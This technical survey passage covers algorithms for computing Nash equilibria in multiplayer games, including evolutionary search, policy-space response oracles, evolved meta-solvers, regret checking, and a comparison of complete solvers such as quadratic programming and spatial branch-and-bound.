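Suppose each player's population contains the sets AB, AD and BD. If both play AB, each earns 11. A player who switches to AD still earns 11, and one who switches to BD earns 10, so both players have a regret of 0 within their populations. But a player who switched to AC would earn 14, by sharing A and having C alone. The true regret is therefore 3, which the search can't detect until mutation or crossover adds C to the population.

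Regret within a population is therefore never larger than the true regret, and it can be zero at a profile far from an equilibrium. Bigger and more varied populations reduce this risk but require more computation, because comparing every combination of 50 candidates per player takes 2,500 games with two players and 125,000 with three.

Konak and Kulturel-Konak report that RNESGA can converge to several equilibria in a single run on knapsack games with two and three players, and on other games from the literature. Fitness based only on payoff did poorly with three players, which fits their observation that equilibria usually have lower payoffs than other profiles. This supports using regret as the target, but three players is still few, and the approach has an advantage only if the populations contain the relevant deviations.

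An optimiser can remove that weakness by computing the true best reply. In an *integer programming game*, each player's strategies are the whole-number solutions to a set of constraints, and an integer programming solver can find the best one without listing them all. Lee, Hildebrand and colleagues (2025) combined this with best-response dynamics, in which players take turns switching to their best reply, to look for the best pure equilibrium of a game about preventing invasive species from spreading through lakes and rivers. The game had 84 counties as players, whereas earlier methods were typically limited to two or three players. Such a solver is also a sensible final check on the profile RNESGA returns, since one best-reply calculation per player gives the profile's true regret.

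### Policy-space response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) build up a list of strategies for each player, adding one best reply at a time. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as a generalisation of the older double oracle algorithm. They designed it for games like poker, where a strategy is a complete plan for every situation, called a *policy*. Each list is a growing population, but the algorithm does not create new members by random variation and never discards any.

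1. Start with one policy per player.
2. Compute every player's payoff for every combination of the policies found so far. This gives a small payoff table, the *meta-game*.
3. Choose a mixture of each player's policies, for example a Nash equilibrium of the small table. The part of the program that does this is the *meta-solver*.
4. For each player, find a best reply to the others' mixtures among all the policies in the full game, not only those in the table. The routine that does this is the *oracle*.
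5. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 2.

If step 3 uses an exact equilibrium of the table and no player has a better reply to it in the full game, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

In the knapsack example, suppose both players start with AD. The best reply to AD is BC, with a payoff of 18, so both players add it. In one equilibrium of the resulting four-cell table, player 1 plays AD and earns 17 while player 2 plays BC and earns 18. The oracle finds nothing better for either player, so the search ends after evaluating four of the 121 combinations of sets that fit. It does not reach the equilibrium in which one player takes AB and earns 16 while the other takes AC and earns 14. A different starting point, or a meta-solver that picked another equilibrium of the small table, could have led to a different result.

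PSRO saves the most work when an equilibrium involves only a few policies. In matching pennies with 100 options, the populations must eventually include all 100. Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the double oracle algorithm can take exponentially many steps even in zero-sum games.

The payoff table is the main obstacle as players are added. If each of n players has k policies, the table has kⁿ cells, each with one payoff per player.

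| Policies per player | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 313 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |

PSRO replaces a game that has too many strategies with a smaller one, but the smaller game still grows exponentially with the number of players. With five players and 100 policies each, a program that played a thousand combinations per second would need about four months to fill the table, even if one play of each combination were enough.

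Step 3 also gets harder. Linear programming quickly finds the equilibrium of the table in two-player zero-sum games, but with three or more players, finding it is a general equilibrium problem again. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes PSRO for any number of players but gives the linear program only for two. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) defines its games for n players but then considers only the two-player case.

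With more players, meta-solvers therefore usually use an approximation. The simplest weights all policies equally. Another is *regret matching*, which keeps a running total for each policy of how much more the player would have earned by using it. It then plays the policies in proportion to their positive totals, repeats this many times and returns the average mixture.

### Evolving the meta-solver

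*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used evolutionary search to improve the meta-solver itself. The work, from Google DeepMind, uses the company's AlphaEvolve system, in which a language model mutates candidate computer programs. The population therefore contains methods for finding equilibria, not strategy profiles.

1. The first program weights all policies evenly.
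2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program at random, favouring those with good scores.
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites parts of the parent's code.
4. The new program runs as the meta-solver inside PSRO on four training games. Its score is the players' remaining regret, averaged over the players, and lower is better.
5. If the program works, it joins the population.

The training games were three-player Kuhn poker, where each player has one card; two-player Leduc poker, a larger game; four-card Goofspiel, a bidding game; and liar's dice with five-sided dice. These games were small enough to compute payoffs and best replies exactly, so the scores had no noise.

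The result, SHOR-PSRO, combines a version of regret matching with a pull towards whichever single policy currently earns the most. This pull falls from 30 percent of the mixture to 5 percent over 75 rounds. SHOR-PSRO also uses one solver to choose which opponents to train against and another to produce the final answer.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the program to find out which ones mattered, and wrote a simpler version by hand, *PM-PSRO*. At each step, it calculates the payoff of each of a player's policies against the other players' current mixtures, subtracts the plain average of these payoffs, and adds each result to that policy's running total. It then plays the policies in proportion to their positive totals. If three policies would earn 3, 1 and 2, the first step adds 1, −1 and 0, and the player puts all the weight on the first policy. PM-PSRO returns the average mixture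 over all steps. It starts with 1,000 steps and adds 20 for every new policy in the population.

Both programs were compared with established meta-solvers after 100 rounds on 18 games, including the four training games. Both ranked in the top three on every game and had the lowest average regret on 12. However, only three of the 18 games have more than two players, and all three are small poker games.

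A second set of tests used random games with three to five players and 20 to 100 strategies each. For each of six game sizes, Li and colleagues generated 1,000 games with normally distributed payoffs and 1,000 with uniformly distributed payoffs. They made every game zero-sum by subtracting the players' average payoff in each cell. PSRO began with one random strategy per player and ran for as many rounds as there were strategies. The established meta-solvers mostly stopped improving before the halfway point. SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO kept improving and finished with lower regret at every size.

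These tests partly avoid the problem with random games. When payoffs sum to zero, what is good for one player tends to be bad for the others, so pure equilibria are rarer than in games with independent payoffs. But payoffs still average out when players mix many strategies. If three players each mix 100 strategies evenly in one of the games with normal payoffs, the best strategy beats the average by only about 0.02, while single payoffs typically vary by about 0.8. Mixing evenly is therefore a good approximation to an equilibrium and requires no search, so it would have been a useful baseline.

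Li and colleagues also average the error over the players, so with five players ε could be up to five times the figure they report.

### Overfitting to the training games

An evolved program can overfit to the games used to score it. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing each simplified program with the original on the four training games and on the 14 others. The percentages below are converted from their scores, which average the middle half of the games on a logarithmic scale.

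| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Regret on training games | Regret on other games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove regret matching | about 200 times as high | about 19 times as high |
| Remove the pull towards the best single policy | 17% higher | 5% lower |
| Keep all settings constant over time | 27% higher | 4% lower |
| Use the training solver for the final answer too | 40% lower | 5% lower |
| Replace everything with PM-PSRO | 9% higher | 13% lower |

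Nearly all of the performance comes from regret matching. The pull towards the best policy and the changing settings helped a little on the training games and hurt slightly on the others, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The separate solver for the final answer was worse even on the training games, so evolution had kept an unhelpful part. The middle half of the four training games is only two games, so small differences in that column mean little.

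Li and colleagues also evolved a program for *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which adjusts a player's strategy separately at each decision point in a game. This program overfitted more strongly. Their simplified version had about six times the evolved program's regret on the training games but 24 percent less regret on the other games.

The simplified CFR program may still be overfitted to the number of rounds it was run for. It leaves out the first 500 rounds when it computes its average strategy, and Li and colleagues measured its regret after 1,000 rounds on every game. Anyone who stopped it after 400 rounds would get back the strategy it started with. Testing on new games does not detect this problem, but testing with different numbers of rounds would.

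Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran AlphaEvolve only once for each method, so another run might produce different programs. They have no proof that their programs converge. They tested only games with fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations, because computing exact regrets in larger ones would have taken too much computation. In the large games that PSRO was designed for, a learning algorithm usually has to find the best replies, and it may miss a profitable deviation just as a small population can. A better meta-solver also does not shrink the payoff table. For four players with 50 policies each, the table has 6.25 million cells and 25 million payoffs, and the evolved programs need all of them.

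## Checking a result and comparing it with other solvers

An evolutionary algorithm returns a strategy profile and a fitness value. The fitness may not show how close the profile is to an equilibrium, because it may be an average over players, a count of comparisons won, or a payoff against opponents that have since changed. If the game has a payoff table, a few lines of code can separately check how close the profile is.

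### The checking procedure

1. Scale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. To do this, subtract the player's lowest payoff and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest.
2. Hold the other players' mixtures fixed and compute the expected payoff of each of the player's pure strategies. Six players with six strategies each have 36 of these in total.
3. Subtract what the player's current mixture earns from the best of them. The result is the player's regret.
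4. Report the largest regret as ε.
5. Improve the profile with a local method and repeat steps 2 to 4.

For six players with six strategies, this means going through 279,936 payoffs, which takes a computer well under a second.

Step 1 makes ε comparable between games without changing the equilibria. Ganzfried (2020), in *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, counts a game as solved if ε is at most 0.001, a threshold from earlier work by Kimmo Berg and Tuomas Sandholm. But if no payoff is negative, Ganzfried divides by the highest payoff without subtracting the lowest. Payoffs between 90 and 100 then become 0.9 to 1, so an ε of 0.001 is 1 percent of the range instead of 0.1 percent.

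Step 2 only needs to check pure deviations, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Wang and colleagues prove this as a lemma.

Evolutionary algorithms are often slow at the final adjustment, and a local method can do it much faster. Suppose a search on the three-player game with nine equilibria returns probabilities of 0.26, 0.49 and 0.34 for s11, s21 and s31. All three players mix, so at a nearby equilibrium each must be indifferent between their two strategies, which gives three equations. Newton's method replaces each equation with its tangent at the current point and solves the resulting linear equations.

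| Newton steps | Profile | ε after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.34 | 0.0024 |
| 1 | 0.2494, 0.4992, 0.3330 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.250003, 0.500003, 0.333333 | 0.0000006 |

The exact equilibrium is (1/4, 1/2, 1/3). Newton's method needs the right supports, so the user removes strategies with tiny probabilities, solves, and then retests every pure strategy, including the removed ones. The method can also produce negative probabilities, and it fails when the equilibria form a continuous line. In either case the original profile is the better answer. A very small ε shows only that no player can gain much by deviating, and the nearest exact equilibrium may still be far away.

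### When the measured ε is too low

A candidate that does well against its own population may still not be an equilibrium of the full game. In the knapsack example of the previous section, where both players chose items A and B, each player's regret was 0 within the populations but 3 in the full game.

The same problem arises when there are too many pure strategies to test and a search has to look for the best reply. If the search misses it, the measured regret is too low. An optimiser that also gives an upper bound on the best payoff limits how large the regret can be. In the knapsack example each player earns 11. Suppose the search finds only the reply BC, worth 13, so the regret is at least 2. Allowing fractions of items makes the problem easy to solve and can only raise the best payoff. The best fractional choice is all of C and D and two thirds of B, worth 16.33, so the regret is at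 most 5.33. The regret ε therefore lies between 2 and 5.33, and its true value is 3.

With a simulator, there is usually no such upper bound, so the user can only report that ε is at least the measured value and state how many starting points and evaluations the best-reply search used. It helps to run that search with a different algorithm from the one that found the profile, because the same algorithm may miss the same deviations again.

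Random noise makes the regret look too large. Choosing the best deviation with one set of samples and measuring its gain with a fresh set removes this bias.

*Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) is a good example of careful checking. Ganzfried computed the best replies by linear programming and again by dynamic programming, and the two agreed to within 10⁻¹². When the solver had worked on a simplified game that left out certain bad moves, the check included them. Ganzfried describes the checks as numerical rather than exact proofs.

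Software may also report a different quantity. Černý and colleagues point out that OpenSpiel, a free library of games and algorithms, reports the players' average regret by default for one of its solvers.

Another useful comparison is with the ε of a profile that needs no search, such as the even mixture. Ganzfried's 2020 paper reports that, in random games with five players and ten strategies each, the average ε after 1,000 rounds was 0.043 for *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly replies to the others' average past play, and 0.064 for counterfactual regret minimisation. If everyone mixed all ten strategies evenly, ε would be about 0.006.

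### Other kinds of solver

*Support enumeration* solves the indifference equations for one combination of supports at a time. Porter and colleagues speed it up by backtracking when a partial choice of supports cannot lead to an equilibrium.

*Path-following* methods start from an easier game with a known equilibrium and follow that equilibrium as the game changes back into the original. The global Newton method adds bonuses to the payoffs large enough to leave only one equilibrium, then shrinks them to zero. The path can pass through the original game several times, so one run may find several equilibria. When Turocy ran it on a version of the three-player game, it found seven of the nine equilibria, but not the one with payoffs of 9, 8 and 12. Support enumeration had found a different seven before it stalled, and together the two lists contain all nine.

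The *logit* method changes how accurately the players choose instead of changing their payoffs. Each player uses a strategy with probability proportional to e^(λ × payoff). The method follows a path that starts at λ = 0, where everyone mixes evenly, and approaches an equilibrium as λ grows. Turocy called this the most reliable way to find one equilibrium with three or more players, and attributed its reliability to the time he had spent on the program rather than any theoretical advantage. On the three-player game, it led to the equilibrium where players 1 and 2 mix evenly, which is worse for everyone than the equilibrium with payoffs of 9, 8 and 12.

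Ganzfried's 2020 paper reproduces Berg and Sandholm's tests of the methods in Gambit on nine classes of GAMUT games with three players and three strategies per player. A run counted as a failure if the program got stuck, returned nothing, or returned a profile with ε above 0.001.

| Gambit method | Failure rate, lowest to highest class |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0–1% |
| Simplicial subdivision | 0–3% |
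| Global Newton | 0.1–30% |
| Support enumeration with polynomial equations | 0–50% |
| Iterated polymatrix approximation | 0–96% |
| Minimising v | 92–100% |

The last row is relevant here because Pavlidis and colleagues also minimised v, using population-based algorithms. The high failure rates on these small games are probably due to an old implementation as well as local minima, so they don't show that v is a bad score to minimise.

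*Gradient descent* works on much larger games. ADIDAS, which Ian Gemp and colleagues introduced in 2022, follows a path like the logit one while using gradient descent to reduce average regret. It samples entries of the payoff table as needed, so it can handle games with billions of outcomes. Its gradient estimates are biased, and it converges only locally, so it may not reach an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues' gradient method, from a 2020 conference paper that appeared online in 2025, is simpler but needs the full table. It does not learn from earlier games. They compared it with fictitious play, regret matching and a specialised two-player method.

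*Quadratic programming* expresses the equilibrium conditions as equations and solves them with an optimiser such as Gurobi. For each pure strategy, the probability multiplied by the regret must be zero, so a player either doesn't use the strategy or loses nothing by using it. With more than three players, the payoffs contain products of three or more probabilities. Ganzfried's 2020 version introduces new variables for these products, so that every equation multiplies at most two variables. A game with six players and six strategies each needs about 71,000 of these variables. In the 2020 tests, random games with three players and five strategies each took 0.86 seconds on average, but 58 percent of the games with five players and three strategies each exceeded the 15-minute limit.

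Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, removed the yes-or-no variables from the earlier version of the method. This cut the average time for three players with six strategies from 18.9 to 7.0 seconds. The paper also extended the method to games with hidden information. The method solved three-player Kuhn poker with certain bad moves removed in 2.5 seconds. It had not solved the full game after 24 hours, whereas Gambit's logit method took about two and a half minutes.

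In the 2026 paper, Ganzfried set finite limits on variables that had been unbounded, and the solver then solved the full game in 0.6 to 16.3 seconds. Tighter limits did not always make it faster. The fastest run limited only one group of variables, and adding a simple limit on another group made it 25 times slower. Each setting had only one run, so the differences may partly be due to chance.

### Spatial branch-and-bound

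Quadratic programming solvers already use a form of spatial branch-and-bound, and Černý and colleagues designed a version specifically for equilibria. Like Ganzfried's solver, it is *complete*, which means it will find an equilibrium if it runs long enough.

The products of probabilities make the problem difficult, so the solver replaces each product with a range bounded by linear functions. If x and y can each be anything between 0 and 1, the range for their product at x = y = 0.5 is 0 to 0.5. The resulting problem is easy to solve, and its solution gives a lower bound on the true minimum. To tighten the bound, the solver splits the range of a variable in two and treats each half separately. With x between 0 and 0.5, the range for the product at the middle of the box (x = 0.25, y = 0.5) is 0.25 wide instead of 0.5.

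Černý and colleagues minimise the following score, where δᵢ(a) is the probability that player i gives to pure strategy a, uᵢ(a) is what a would earn, and vᵢ is a number at least as high as the player's best payoff:

largest value of δᵢ(a) × (vᵢ − uᵢ(a)) over all players and strategies.

The score is zero exactly at the equilibria. If the solver stops early, ε is at most the score times the largest number of strategies any player has. With six strategies, a score of 0.0001 means ε is at most 0.0006.

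The algorithm has two stages.

1. A fast local optimiser (an interior-point method) finds a profile with a low score, which need not be an equilibrium.
2. Branch-and-bound starts from that profile. It computes a lower bound for each region of possible profiles and discards the region if the bound is higher than the best score so far. It splits the remaining regions and continues until it reaches a score of zero, up to numerical precision.

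A low starting score lets the solver discard many regions early. The earlier programs only look for numbers that satisfy every condition, so they cannot use a starting point this way, because any valid starting point would already be an equilibrium.

The main test used 96 random graphical games with five or six players and three to six strategies each. The networks linking the players were complete graphs, road networks or small-world networks, and payoffs ranged from 0 to 1. Each method had one hour per game on a desktop computer with 16 cores.

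| Method | Complete? | Games that reached the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formulation in Gurobi | Yes | 77 of 96 |
| CMR (Zhang, An and Subrahmanian, 2023) | Yes | 76 of 96 |
| Spatial branch-and-bound | Yes | 0 |
| Spatial branch-and-bound, stopped early | Only if it continues | 0 |
| ADIDAS | No | 0 |

CMR was faster on several of the road networks, but the new solver was consistently faster on the rest and was also very precise. The Gurobi-based methods typically reached an ε between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ when they finished, and branch-and-bound was in some cases several orders of magnitude more precise than the alternatives.

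The early-stopping version ended once it roughly matched ADIDAS's ε. It was faster than ADIDAS on the smaller games and took about as long on games with six players and five or six strategies. ADIDAS's equilibria are approximate, and the comparison didn't require ADIDAS to reach a particular ε, so its record of 96 out of 96 is weaker than branch-and-bound's.

The games are harder than most GAMUT games, many of which have a pure equilibrium that is easy to find, but they are still small. The new solver needs the full payoff table, and Černý and colleagues say the size of that table is the main reason large games still can't be solved.

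Complete solvers can also look for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Černý and colleagues tested whether adding this goal speeds up the older solvers, as it had in two-player games. It helped on random games, but on the graphical games the effects were mixed, and it sometimes slowed the solvers down.

### No direct comparison with evolutionary methods

Nobody appears to have published a test of an evolutionary algorithm against ADIDAS, quadratic programming or spatial branch-and-bound on the same games. Differential evolution has been compared with Lemke–Howson and simplicial subdivision on two-player games. For games with continuous strategies, *A Differential Evolution Algorithm Based on Nikaido-Isoda Function for Solving Nash Equilibrium* (2016) compares its method with another evolutionary algorithm. Pavlidis and colleagues used Gambit to list the equilibria of their games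 but did not compare its performance with that of their own methods.

Indirect comparisons are not very informative. For example, any method that works is fast enough on the three-player game. CMA-ES needed about 3,200 evaluations per equilibrium, which would take a few milliseconds in fast code, and Ganzfried's 2020 program averaged 7 milliseconds on random games of the same size.

Running the 2005 algorithms on the 96 graphical games would be a much better test, and Černý and colleagues have published their code. The time limit would allow a serious attempt, since a computer processing a billion payoffs per second could evaluate v about 13 million times in an hour on the largest of these games.

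### Which method to use

| Game | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Two players with opposed payoffs | Linear programming |
| Payoff table fits in memory | Scan the pure profiles, then logit or spatial branch-and-bound |
| Small game, all equilibria wanted | Support enumeration, with a check for supports it could not resolve |
| Smooth payoffs with a potential function | A standard optimiser |
| Table too large to store, but easy to sample | ADIDAS or PSRO |
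| Payoffs from a simulator, payoffs with jumps, or strategies made of many smaller choices | Evolutionary search, with a separate search for best replies |

Evolutionary search makes the most sense in the last row, because it needs only payoffs, not their formulas or slopes. Rezaee makes this case in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, noting that many mathematical methods work only for particular kinds of game, such as those with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Evolutionary search can run on any game, but it may not solve it. The best evidence for using it on such problems is the 2007 electricity-market study, in which a genetic algorithm found exact pure equilibria among up to 30 producers.

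Evolutionary search is a poor first choice for a game whose payoff table fits in memory. It is also a poor choice if the user needs a proof, for example that no equilibrium gives every player at least a certain payoff. Coevolution is unsuitable if the equilibrium is likely to be mixed, because the populations tend to circle it. A population method can still be useful on a small game if the user wants several equilibria quickly and can accept missing some.

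An evolutionary algorithm can also supply the starting point for another solver. According to the Gambit Project's manual, Gambit's simplicial subdivision method accepts a file of starting profiles, one per line. However, Turocy warns that the equilibrium the method finds can be arbitrarily far from the starting point, so starting close to an equilibrium does not guarantee finding that one.

If a game has too many strategies to list in a payoff table, the user can build a small table from the strategies that survived in the final populations, solve it exactly, and then search the full game for better replies. This is PSRO with an evolved starting population. Černý and colleagues suggest using their solver for the small tables in such methods.

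Spatial branch-and-bound could start from an evolved profile instead of the local optimiser's result. The user sets each vᵢ to the player's best-reply payoff, which makes the starting score at most the profile's ε. With an ε of 0.001, the solver could discard every region whose lower bound is above 0.001. A bad starting profile would slow the solver without weakening the guarantee, since it would still search every region it could not rule out.
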